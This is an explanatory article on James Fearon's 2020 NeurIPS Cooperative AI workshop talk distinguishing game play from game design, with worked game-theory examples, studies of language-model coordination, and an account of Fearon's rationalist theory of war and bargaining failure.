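# James Fearon's talk at the NeurIPS 2020 Cooperative AI workshop: playing games well and designing them well

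## The workshop, its speakers and what Fearon said

James Fearon is a political scientist at Stanford University, best known for a theory of why states fight wars when a bargain would leave both sides better off. In *Two Kinds of Cooperative AI Challenges*, a talk to AI researchers on 12 December 2020, Fearon said that cooperation poses two problems. One is reaching a good outcome under the existing rules, and the other is changing the rules.

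Fearon spoke at the first Cooperative AI workshop, held online as part of NeurIPS 2020, one of the largest conferences in machine learning. The organisers were Thore Graepel and Yoram Bachrach of the AI laboratory DeepMind, Allan Dafoe of Oxford, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto, Kate Larson of the University of Waterloo, Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, and Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2020), the speakers recorded their talks beforehand and participants could watch them early. Only the question sessions, the posters and the closing remarks were live.

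*Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), the workshop's statement of aims, described problems of cooperation as those in which agents look for ways to jointly improve their welfare. The agents can be people or machines, and the examples ranged from highway driving to disarmament and climate change. The organisers wanted AI researchers to treat all of these as one class of problem, called Cooperative AI. They aimed to build machines that can cooperate, and to use machine learning to help whole populations cooperate, for instance through better mechanism design. Mechanism design means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested participants bring about a desired result, so rule-making was already on the workshop's agenda before Fearon raised it.

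The statement named four capabilities on which research might concentrate: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments they can rely on, and devising bargains and institutions. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), the long agenda paper that accompanied the workshop, illustrated the four with self-driving cars. A car needs to understand that a pedestrian hurrying along while looking at a phone may not have noticed it. It also needs to understand what a police officer is communicating with a wave of the hand. Commitment matters when a driver makes room for another car and wants some assurance that the other car will move on across the lane and not stay in it. Institutions matter when a city sets congestion charges that leave road users better off as a group. In this literature, "institution" covers rules, norms and shared expectations,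 so both unwritten customs and constitutions count.

### Games, equilibria and mixed motives

The terms "game play" and "game design" in Fearon's title use the language of game theory. A game is a model of a situation in which each party's result depends on what all of them do. The model specifies who the players are, what they can do, what they know and how much each outcome is worth to them (their payoffs). For example, two drivers who arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge are in a game, because each can go or wait and neither can tell how well either choice will turn out without knowing what the other will do.

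A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. The bridge example has two obvious equilibria. If the eastbound driver goes and the westbound driver waits, neither has reason to switch, and the same holds with the roles reversed. An equilibrium can still be bad for the players, who can be stuck in one that they would all prefer to leave together.

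The drivers also have mixed motives. Their interests partly agree, because neither wants to meet in the middle, and partly conflict, because each would like to cross first. Dafoe and colleagues place mixed motives between pure common interest and pure conflict, and argue that pure conflict is rare. If two players have two options each and rank the outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Yet many of AI's best-known successes up to 2020 were in chess, Go and two-player poker, which are games of pure conflict and give the players no reason to cooperate.

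To see how far this skewed the field, Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers by keyword and counted citations. Of the citations that machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers made to multi-agent research, around 10 to 15 percent went to work on pure conflict. The share was 2 percent for economics papers and 4 percent for other multi-agent papers. Dafoe and colleagues concede that keywords are a rough measure, but the gap is large. One innocent explanation they offer is that two-player games of pure conflict are unusually easy to solve and come with guarantees that other games lack.

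The field that grew out of the workshop has since moved towards mixed-motive settings, where agents' goals overlap but also conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings* defends this focus partly by arguing that companies already have commercial reasons to make AI agents with shared goals work well together.

### The programme

Bachrach and Hadfield welcomed attendees, and then Dafoe and Graepel gave a half-hour opening presentation with the same title as the agenda paper. Five invited talks followed.

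Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin argued that as robots and software agents become more common, they will have to work with teammates they have never encountered. No one can plan such a team's strategy in advance, so each agent has to be ready to cooperate with many kinds of partner.

Hadfield spoke next, on the subject closest to Fearon's. She argued that preferences, incentives to coordinate and promises between pairs cannot by themselves explain the extent of human cooperation. People also depend, she said, on rules that third parties enforce, mainly by helping to punish those who break the community's norms. She concluded that AI researchers should build such rules and sanctions into agents' training environments so that the agents can learn to take part in them. She focused on how agents come to live within a system of norms, while Fearon, who followed her, asked who or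 what might design one.

Kraus described software that assists human operators who handle large numbers of requests, such as specialists supervising treatment in patients' homes, people remotely driving autonomous vehicles that need help, and bankers serving customers online. The software watches the operators, learns from them and makes recommendations, and can eventually take over many of their tasks. She wanted to reduce the number of operators and increase users' satisfaction.

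The last invited speaker was William Isaac of DeepMind, whose earlier research was on machine learning in American criminal justice. The organisers published no abstract for his talk, *Can Cooperation make AI (and Society) Fairer?* (Isaac, 2020), so there is no written record of his answer.

Larson then chaired a panel with Natasha Jaques of Google, Jeffrey Rosenschein of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. Four short talks presented the best of the submitted papers, and Horvitz gave the closing remarks.

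The Cooperative AI Foundation lists 26 submitted papers, which show what AI researchers were doing about cooperation in 2020. Going by their titles, most concern how agents coordinate, learn from one another or infer what someone else wants. Very few are about choosing rules. The clearest example is a paper on learning to design fair and private voting rules. All four prizewinning papers dealt with agents that learn, help or collaborate.

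### The talk

The written sources for what Fearon said are his one-paragraph abstract and one sentence in the agenda paper. The conference also had a video of the talk, listed in the agenda paper's references as number 38938227 on the hosting site SlidesLive.

Fearon began by observing that humans routinely face two types of cooperation problem. In the game-play problem, people with certain preferences and constraints must work out how to reach an outcome that is good for them collectively. The drivers at the bridge face this problem. They can't widen the road now, so they need to settle who goes first.

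In the game-design problem, someone tries to "design, shape, or shove" the constraints so that people who still make their own choices reach a better collective result. In the bridge example, this could mean adding a second lane or a traffic light with fines for ignoring it. The word "shove" suggests that Fearon did not think rules are always designed neatly from scratch.

Fearon included preferences, along with constraints, among the things a designer might alter. This seems to conflict with the agenda paper, in which Dafoe and colleagues define Cooperative AI as a field that takes agents' fundamental preferences as given. They leave the shaping of a machine's preferences to research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems want what their human principals intend. The disagreement may be small, because Fearon may have meant only changes like the effect of a fine, which alters what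 a driver prefers to do at a red light but not what the driver ultimately cares about. If he did mean deeper changes, such as those that education or a shift in social norms can bring about, then part of his game-design problem falls outside the field he was addressing.

Fearon described both problems in economists' terms. Game play is a problem of equilibrium selection. A game can have several equilibria, some better for everyone than others, and the players have to reach a good one. Game design is mechanism design by a "social planner", an imagined official who sets the rules for the welfare of the whole group. Fearon's quotation marks around the term are apt, since real rules come from legislatures, firms and treaty conferences whose members have their own interests.

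Pairing game play with equilibrium selection also implies a limit on game play, because selection helps only if the game has a good equilibrium. If every equilibrium is bad, even perfectly informed players who are eager to talk will get a bad outcome, and the only way to avoid this is to change the game.

The distinction is much older than economics. Fearon traced it to a long tradition of political philosophy and gave state-of-nature arguments as his example. A philosopher making such an argument imagines people living without any government and works out how they would fare, which is a problem of play under given conditions. The philosopher then turns to design and asks what sort of authority these people would have reason to set up. Hobbes's *Leviathan* is the most famous case, though Fearon's abstract names no philosopher. Political theorists would recognise both problems, and the talk's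 new contribution was to present them to people who build AI.

Fearon said it is "fairly clear" how AI can help with game play and less clear how it can help with game design. He gave no reasons in the abstract, but other work at the workshop supports the first point. Stone's adaptable teammates and Kraus's assistants both work within situations that someone else has set up, as do most of the systems in the submitted papers. Fearon's doubt about design makes most sense for rules on a larger scale than an auction's, since Dafoe and colleagues could already point to software that designed auctions. He closed with a question about rules on that larger scale: "could there be an AI of constitutional design?"

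Fearon framed the question as one about an AI that designs the rules of a game "for other agents" but does not play in it. The abstract doesn't mention war or the breakdown of bargaining, the subjects that made him well known. Those entered the workshop's agenda through his earlier publications.

### Individual and planner in the agenda paper

Dafoe and colleagues draw a different distinction that is easy to confuse with Fearon's. Researchers who take the individual perspective try to help one agent achieve its goals in a cooperative setting, usually by making it better at understanding, communicating or committing. Those who take the planner perspective try to raise the welfare of a whole population, usually through policies, institutions or central mechanisms. The individual's task is to choose well while anticipating how others will respond, whereas the planner's task, especially with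 large populations, looks more like a problem in statistical physics (a comparison they credit to Kraus), that of finding nudges that would steer the population's overall behaviour.

The planner appears in both accounts, and they agree in the most common cases. For example, someone who sets a congestion charge for the good of a city is both designing a game and acting as a planner. But the agenda paper sorts problems by whose welfare is at stake, while Fearon sorts them by whether the rules are fixed. His game-play problem already concerns the collective outcome, so it does not match the agenda paper's individual perspective.

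The bridge example shows that game play doesn't always go with the individual's perspective, or game design with the planner's. Suppose an app tells approaching drivers who should go first, with no law or fine behind it. Each driver has reason to comply as long as the other does. The app doesn't change the rules, so this is game play, but it serves everyone at the bridge, as a planner would. If a haulage firm instead lobbies for a rule that gives its own lorries priority, it is redesigning the game in the interest of one player. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the individual perspective can lead to designing institutions, and the planner's to improving individual skills. They add that a highly capable cooperator would be able to see the situation as a planner does, and quote Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN Secretary-General, who urged those in international relations to "speak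 for the world".

Economic theory assumes that its "social planner" is benevolent, but a designer of rules may not be. This difference matters for the question Fearon left open, because an AI that is good at designing rules could work for the lobbyist as readily as for the town.

### Reception

Fearon answered questions live for a quarter of an hour in the last of the speakers' sessions, with Jaques as moderator. The organisers listed the session as *Cooperation Inside and Over the Rules of the Game*, which states the distinction rather better than the talk's own title. Players can cooperate inside the rules or over what the rules should be. Unlike "game design", cooperation over the rules suggests that the people who will live under them may have to agree on them. The conference published no transcript of the questions or Fearon's answers, so it is unknown whether he developed the point.

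The one substantial response in print is in the agenda paper, dated 15 December 2020, three days after the workshop. In it, Dafoe and colleagues credit Fearon with the conjecture that designing institutions, or "changing the game", is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

That claim is stronger than any in the abstract, where Fearon wrote that AI's usefulness is less clear for game design. He did not say there whether playing games or designing them is harder for people, or which is more important. The stronger version may well come from the talk itself, since the agenda paper cites the recording, or from conversation, since four of the paper's eight authors also helped organise the workshop. It is best treated as a secondhand account of Fearon's view and as a conjecture, which is what the authors call it.

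Dafoe and colleagues also change Fearon's distinction slightly. A few lines earlier, they explain that an institution may only settle which equilibrium people play, or may intervene more strongly by altering the payoffs or linking one game to another. In that sense, the custom of driving on one side of the road is an institution, but Fearon would have classed it as game play because it doesn't change the game. Only the stronger interventions are cases of "changing the game".

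No lengthier response to the talk has come to light. A search of the preprint server arXiv for papers that cite it finds only the agenda paper. Hadfield's talk seems to have spread somewhat further. BlueDot Impact's course unit on norms and institutions, *Cooperative Infrastructure*, includes a resource with the same title as her talk and nothing by Fearon. Neither fact is strong evidence about influence, because Fearon's talk has no accompanying paper, and authors who took up his distinction could just as easily have cited the agenda paper or the economists and philosophers he got it from.

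## Reaching a good outcome when the rules are fixed

Fearon's abstract gives no example of a game-play problem, but Dafoe and colleagues illustrate their agenda with small two-player games. Three of these show how players can miss a good outcome even when both know the rules. In the tables below, one player chooses a row and the other a column. The row player's payoff comes first.

### The Stag Hunt and Chicken

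In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag if both go after it. Either can instead catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| Hare | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria, one where both hunters hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares. Both prefer the first, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone loses 1.2. Suppose one hunter thinks the other will choose the stag with probability p. Hunting the stag is then worth p − 1.2(1 − p), or 2.2p − 1.2, while hunting hares is worth 0. The stag is better only if p is above 1.2/2.2, or about 55 percent. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so puts the chance at one half, should hunt hares.

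Game theorists call the hare equilibrium "risk-dominant" for this reason, and the stag equilibrium "payoff-dominant". *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) reviews earlier theory showing that persistent small shocks can lead a population to the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run, even though everyone would be better off in the payoff-dominant one.

Talking can solve this problem. If one hunter says "stag" and the other believes it, the listener's best reply is to hunt the stag, which gives the speaker a reason to do as promised. With these payoffs, neither hunter has a motive to lie, since a hunter who plans to catch a hare gets 0 whatever the other does.

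Chicken is harder. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going.

| | Go straight | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Swerve | 0.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Chicken also has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, but each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. The one-lane bridge is an example of this game. Announcing "I'm going straight" may achieve little, because the other driver can pretend not to hear or not to believe it. A driver who could make the announcement binding would win, since the other's best reply would be to swerve. If both drivers made binding announcements at once, they would crash.

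Chicken also has a third equilibrium, in which both drivers randomise. If the other driver goes straight with probability q, the expected payoff is 1 − 0.5q for swerving and 1.5(1 − q) for going straight. The two are equal when q is one half. If both drivers go straight half the time, they crash a quarter of the time and each gets 0.75 on average. If they instead let a fair coin that both can see decide who swerves, neither gains by deviating, and each averages 1. The rules and payoffs are the same in both cases, so the extra 0.25 comes from the shared signal.

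### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeatedly

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Defect | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets 0.5 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. If the players meet only once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and each gets 0 instead of the 1 they would get if both cooperated. Talking can't help, since there is no good equilibrium to select.

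Repeating a game can make cooperation an equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a strategy called grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Let d be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. Two players who follow grim trigger each get 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d). A player who defects gets 1.5 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation therefore holds if 1/(1 − d) ≥ 1.5, or d ≥ 1/3.

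*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, stresses that the players must also not know which round is the last. If they know, both defect in that round because there is no future cooperation to protect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated game, since nobody gains by cooperating with someone who always defects. Many other equilibria lie between mutual defection and full cooperation. According to the folk theorems, patient players can sustain almost any feasible division of payoffs that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Repetition therefore turns a game with one bad equilibrium into a game with many equilibria, good and bad, and the players again have to reach a good one.

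Tit-for-tat, the best-known cooperative strategy, is less secure than it looks. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that it is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning one in which players would want to carry out their threats when the time came, although Dafoe and colleagues list it as one. After a single defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other, and each alternates between getting 1.5 and −0.5, an average of 0.5 a round. A patient player would rather overlook the defection and return to mutual cooperation, which gives 1 a round.

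Repetition is part of game play when the players already expect to meet again, because they are then choosing among the equilibria of the game they have. If someone arranges for them to keep meeting, that person is changing the game, so the repetition no longer counts as game play.

### What AI can contribute

The three games suggest why Fearon found AI's use here "fairly clear": what the players lack in each is something that software might supply.

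One such thing is a convention. *ConventionPlay* (2026), a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar partners, treats a convention as a set of strategies any two of which work together, such as driving on the right or speaking French. Some conventions lead to much better outcomes than others. An agent that can follow several conventions and recognise which one its partner is following has a good chance of joining in. Stone's adaptable teammates were an early version of this idea.

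Reaching a good outcome also requires a good estimate of what the partner will do, which is p in the Stag Hunt. The estimate helps only if the agent acts on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a gap between predicting and acting in games where both players want to match but prefer different options. Researchers tried to close this gap by instructing the model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

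In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open models play 19,200 ten-round matches of four games, including a Stag Hunt, a Prisoner's Dilemma and a game with the same ranking of payoffs as Chicken. In half the matches, each player sent a one-sentence, non-binding message before every round. Players changed their action between rounds 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them. Joint cooperation was 26 to 30 percentage points higher with messages, depending on the game, and payoffs were higher too.

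This is encouraging, but two of the four models account for most of the drop in switching. Without messages, those two switched actions in more than 90% of rounds, even in a game where one action is clearly better. The messages partly corrected an odd behavior of small models that larger ones may not share.

Finally, AI could mediate. *CoopEval* describes a mediator as a third party to which players can hand over their decisions, knowing in advance what it would do in every case. Such a mediator could serve as the coin in Chicken. It also gives players a new option, so it falls between playing a game and redesigning it.

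### Agents from different developers

All this works best if the agents were built or trained together. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, an essay based on research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes what can go wrong otherwise. Two AI teams each train a population of agents until its members treat one another "fairly". Each population reaches a reasonable equilibrium, but probably not the same one, and the result can be a disaster when agents from the two populations meet. This can't happen in chess, because in two-player games of pure conflict any equilibrium strategy is as good as any other. The field's early successes were in such games, so researchers got little practice with the problem.

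*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), which Dafoe co-wrote, gives an example in which two players each choose between options B and S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. An agent that maximises the total will choose B, which yields 5 rather than 4. An agent that looks after the worse-off player will choose S. Under a third standard, maximising the product of the two expected payoffs, the players would toss a coin to decide between B and S. All three standards are impartial, but if one player maximises the total and the other looks after the worse-off player, both get nothing.

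The researchers then trained reinforcement-learning agents separately and paired them up. In games with one obvious cooperative outcome, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents usually cooperated. In lopsided games like the one above, cooperation fell slightly when both agents had learned the same standard of fairness, but sharply when they had learned different ones.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that language models can fail even when they have identical interests. In one of their games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal for free by switching a lamp on or leaving it off, or she can pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. Either player can also stop the game for a small reward.

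"On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good conventions, and each earns the full 10 if both players use it. Players who have never met have no way to know which one to use. If Bob is going to guess from the lamp, signalling is better than removing the wall only if he has a more than 75 percent chance of reading it correctly, so Alice should remove the wall and take the safe 5. Although the prompts told the models that their partners would be independently built, most pairings scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on means cat". In one match it noted that neither convention was inherently preferable and then picked one anyway, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on means dog" was the natural reading.

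When the models wrote programs to play for them, they made similar mistakes. Some paired cat with on because each seemed to come first in its list. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so they paired cat with off. An agent working in German could get a different alphabetical order, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Each pairing played only ten matches in the lamp game, and the main models date from late 2025. But GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast also had high failure rates in seven of the nine tasks, and more capable models don't reliably do better. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2. The commercial incentives that the Cooperative AI Foundation counts on in such cases had not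 yet produced reliable coordination between strangers.

A good outcome is sometimes easier to reach when playing with a copy of oneself. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other player was running the same model, and gave them one round and no chance to talk. On their scale, 0 is the worst equilibrium that treats the players alike and 1 is the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1 in five of seven types of game, and even some small open models scored 0.7 to 0.9 in the Stag Hunt. But several of the open models scored below −0.5 in games where the players have to choose different actions. Copies that reason alike tend to choose the same action, which helps in the Stag Hunt but not when two drivers meet at a one-lane bridge and one has to let the other go first.

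### Mixed motives among language models

Models from different companies use very different strategies when interests conflict. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most lasting ten rounds. Coordination rates were fairly similar, from 62 to 85 percent, but cooperation rates in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

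The models knew which round was the last, so the standard theory predicts no cooperation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth. Affonso also likens some models to tit-for-tat and others to grim trigger, according to how often they cooperate after a defection. That measure doesn't separate the two strategies well, because both answer a defection with a defection. They differ in what they do once the other player returns to cooperating.

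The nine most advanced models in the study played only against fixed strategies, so their results can't show which equilibrium two of them would reach together. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence from smaller models. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the larger of these models cooperated fully with copies of themselves and with one another, but they defected when paired with an 8-billion-parameter model that usually defected. The same model can therefore reach the good equilibrium or the bad one depending on its partner, and testing it alone or against itself would not reveal this risk.

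### Agreeing in advance

One remedy is to give all the agents a common rule. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short instruction telling agents to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. With this rule in their prompts, the models in the lamp game consistently removed the wall. The rule reduced failures in six of the nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It also made agents too cautious. They took the safe option, the equivalent of hunting hare in the Stag Hunt, even in tasks where they had time to establish a convention.

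Stastny and colleagues instead modified their agents to accept several standards of fairness and to switch when they notice that a partner is following a different one. Coordination then failed only when the two agents had no acceptable standard in common. The drawback is that an agent willing to accept either of two standards will always give way to one that insists on its favourite, which gives other agents a reason to insist.

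Developers also have to agree on a common rule before their agents meet. The essay on multipolar deployment suggests several degrees of agreement, from building a single agent together to agreeing only on how their agents will bargain in the most dangerous encounters. One commenter objected that developers who could coordinate fully could deploy one agent, and that the real difficulty is that an agent doesn't know who its partner is. Another replied that developers may be able to agree on far fewer situations than their agents could face, and that an agent can know a good deal about its partner and still fail to coordinate.

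Fearon's judgment holds up as a claim about tools, since AI systems can already signal, predict and follow conventions, but less well for agents whose developers have not consulted one another. Those developers also have to select an equilibrium, and each may prefer the convention that suits its own product.

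## Why bargaining fails, and how Fearon's theory entered the AI agenda

The documented link between Fearon's work on bargaining failure and Cooperative AI is in the agenda paper by Dafoe and colleagues, not in the abstract of his talk. They cite *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), in which he asked why two states would ever fight when both know beforehand that fighting is costly.

### Why a deal should exist

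Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1, such as a strip of territory. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers any division that leaves it more than 0.3, which means giving A less than 0.7. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. Fearon called this interval the bargaining range.

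The range is 0.2 wide because the war would cost the two sides a combined 0.2. In general, if A wins with probability p and the costs are a and b, the range runs from p − a to p + b. If A is stronger, it can demand more, but the width of the range stays the same.

Both sides in the example expect a positive return from war, and both still lose by fighting. Fearon concluded that to explain a war, it isn't enough to show that each side expected a net gain. He made a similar complaint about the argument that wars happen because no world government prevents them. The lack of a government leaves states free to fight, but doesn't explain why they prefer a costly fight to a deal.

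His result needs three assumptions. The states know there is some true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. Neither state likes gambling for its own sake, so half the prize for certain is at least as good as an even chance of all of it. The prize can be divided. Fearon thought none of these especially strong, though he named Hitler as a possible exception to the second.

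### When one side knows something the other does not

Now suppose B doesn't know how strong A is. A may be weak and win a war with probability 0.6, or strong and win with probability 0.8. B makes one final offer, which A can accept or reject by going to war. A weak A will settle for 0.5, and a strong A will settle for 0.7.

If B offers 0.7, A accepts whether it is weak or strong, and B keeps 0.3. If B offers 0.5, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.5, but a strong A fights and B gets 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Let w be the probability that A is weak. B's expected payoff from offering 0.5 is 0.5w + 0.1(1 − w), or 0.1 + 0.4w, which is more than 0.3 whenever w is above one half. If B is 70 percent sure that A is weak, it does best to offer 0.5 and run a 30 percent risk of war.

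A can't prevent this by telling the truth. A weak A gets 0.7 instead of 0.5 if B believes it is strong, so it will also claim to be strong, and B learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proved a similar result for a model in which one state chooses how much to seize and the other accepts this or fights. Announcements that carry no penalty don't change how much the first state seizes or the risk of war, at least when that state doesn't choose its demand at random.

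A costly signal can be more convincing. In the example, sending it would have to lower a weak A's payoff by at least 0.2, the amount A would gain from a successful bluff. Fearon's examples of signals that states use included building weapons, mobilising troops and making public threats that leaders would be punished at home for abandoning. These signals don't remove the danger, because they often show resolve by creating a real risk of war.

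A less obvious difficulty in the example is that a strong A has no reason to give anything up to send a signal, or even to admit inspectors. It gets 0.7 from fighting and would get the same from B if B knew the truth. All the benefit of inspection goes to B, whose expected payoff would rise from 0.38 to 0.44 if w is 0.7. A would need a share of that gain to have a reason to cooperate.

Fearon found both bluffing and concealment in the weeks before the First World War. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders expected Russia to bluster whatever it intended. The German chancellor hid how firmly Germany supported Austria because he didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor. Partly for that reason, the British foreign secretary may not have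 understood until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning.

In 1904 Russia and Japan disagreed about their relative strength. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. When the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1, the bargaining range shrinks and may vanish. Fearon argued that fully rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate, and that such a disagreement must therefore come from private information. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew more about its own relatively untested army. Japan could not simply announce how good its army was, because the Russians had no reason to believe it.

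### When a promise will not hold

War can also break out when neither side has any secrets. Suppose A and B compete for a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and a war in the first period decides who gets both prizes. A's chance of winning is 0.3 now but will rise to 0.8 in the second period. If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3, where 0.1 is what it loses by fighting.

If B waits, A will be strong enough to dictate terms in the second period. War would then be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to B, so A will offer it no more than that. Even if A gives up the whole first prize, B gets at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 from peace, so B attacks.

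Both sides could do better than war. War now is worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A. If B took the first prize and 0.4 of the second, B would get 1.4 and A would get 0.6. A would gladly sign such an agreement, but B knows that in the second period A could demand 0.9 instead of the promised 0.6, so A loses because it cannot commit to keeping the agreement.

Whether B fights or waits depends on the size of the shift and on who makes the last demand. With these numbers, B would wait if A's chance of winning were going to rise to 0.6 or less. If B made the last demand, it could keep 0.3 in the second period and would be indifferent between war and peace.

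Fearon argued that preventive wars happen because a rising state can't commit to sharing its gains later. Scholars had long explained these wars by the fear of a rising rival. Fearon held that the rival's growth is not enough to explain them, since the two states could in principle share the gains over time.

He saw the same problem in two other situations. One is a first-strike advantage. If each of two equal opponents would win with probability 0.7 by attacking first, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, attacking first is worth 0.6 to each. These values total 1.2, so no division of a prize worth 1 will satisfy both. Both would gain by agreeing not to attack, but neither can trust the other to keep the agreement. The other situation is a dispute over strategic territory, where a concession strengthens the state that receives it and lets it demand more.

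### Stakes that cannot be divided

Fearon's third explanation was that some prizes don't allow compromise. For example, the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would take the Spanish throne. He found this explanation less convincing than the other two, because states can pay each other, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. The United States bought Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Fearon thought that when states can't find such a compromise, the cause is usually domestic politics rather than the prize itself.

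Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate explanation. Suppose A and B can't divide the prize in the first example, but can hold a lottery that A wins with probability 0.6. A then expects 0.6 and B expects 0.4, which is 0.1 more for each than war. But if B loses the lottery, it has nothing, while a war would still be worth 0.3, so it has reason to fight anyway. The problem is therefore that the two sides have no way to commit to the result.

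### What the agenda paper took from this work

AI safety researchers were discussing Fearon's theory before the workshop. In January 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk listed his three explanations in its research agenda. The Center used Powell's argument to set aside indivisible stakes, suggesting that two countries that both trusted a war simulator could let a simulated war decide who got the disputed territory. Graepel and colleagues later invited workshop papers on topics including commitment problems and bargaining agents.

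Dafoe and colleagues list five works by Fearon, including the talk. They cite his 1995 article when they explain why communication may fail in Chicken, where each driver has an incentive to misrepresent their intentions. They cite it again, together with Powell, for the claim that rational agents fail to cooperate only because of information or commitment problems. In a footnote, they mention the view that indivisibility also depends on an inability to commit.

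Dafoe and colleagues partly organise the agenda paper around the same division. They present understanding and communication as responses to missing information, then turn to commitment because cooperation can fail even when everyone is fully informed. They also note that the two problems are often intertwined in practice and that solving one can sometimes substitute for solving the other.

To address the problem of private information, Dafoe and colleagues discuss costly signals, such as a good grade in a hard course, and several ways AI might make honesty easier. AI could help design procedures in which telling the truth is each party's best strategy, or act as a trusted mediator. Cryptography could let one party use another's data for a narrow purpose without seeing the rest. In Fearon's setting, a state might prove one fact about its forces without exposing its war plans, although their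 own examples are medical research and contact tracing.

Dafoe and colleagues describe commitment devices that either change a party's incentives, as a penalty does, or remove some of its options. A promise that depends on what others do is especially useful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who could commit to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates would solve the problem. Such promises are hard to make alone, so people usually make them jointly, through contracts that a court will enforce. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that software contracts and trusted hardware could enforce some of these promises without a central authority. They also want researchers to develop languages for writing commitments and algorithms for finding the best ones.

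These tools would make threats as well as promises more credible. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that commitments requiring everyone's consent may favour cooperation more than those one party can make alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a related danger that AI systems or their overseers will rush to commit to tough demands before their rivals do. Transparency might let rivals detect such commitments early, but it also makes them more tempting, because a commitment works only if the other side can see it.

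### When the future makes bargaining harder

Dafoe and colleagues do not cite another directly relevant article by Fearon, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Political scientists had used the logic of repeated games to argue that states cooperate more easily when they expect a long future together. Fearon replied that states must first agree on what to enforce, and they usually have many possible treaties to choose from and prefer different ones. He therefore modelled cooperation in two phases, first bargaining over the terms and then a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A long future makes the second phase easier but can make the first harder, because a state that expects to live with a treaty for decades has more reason to hold out for a better one.

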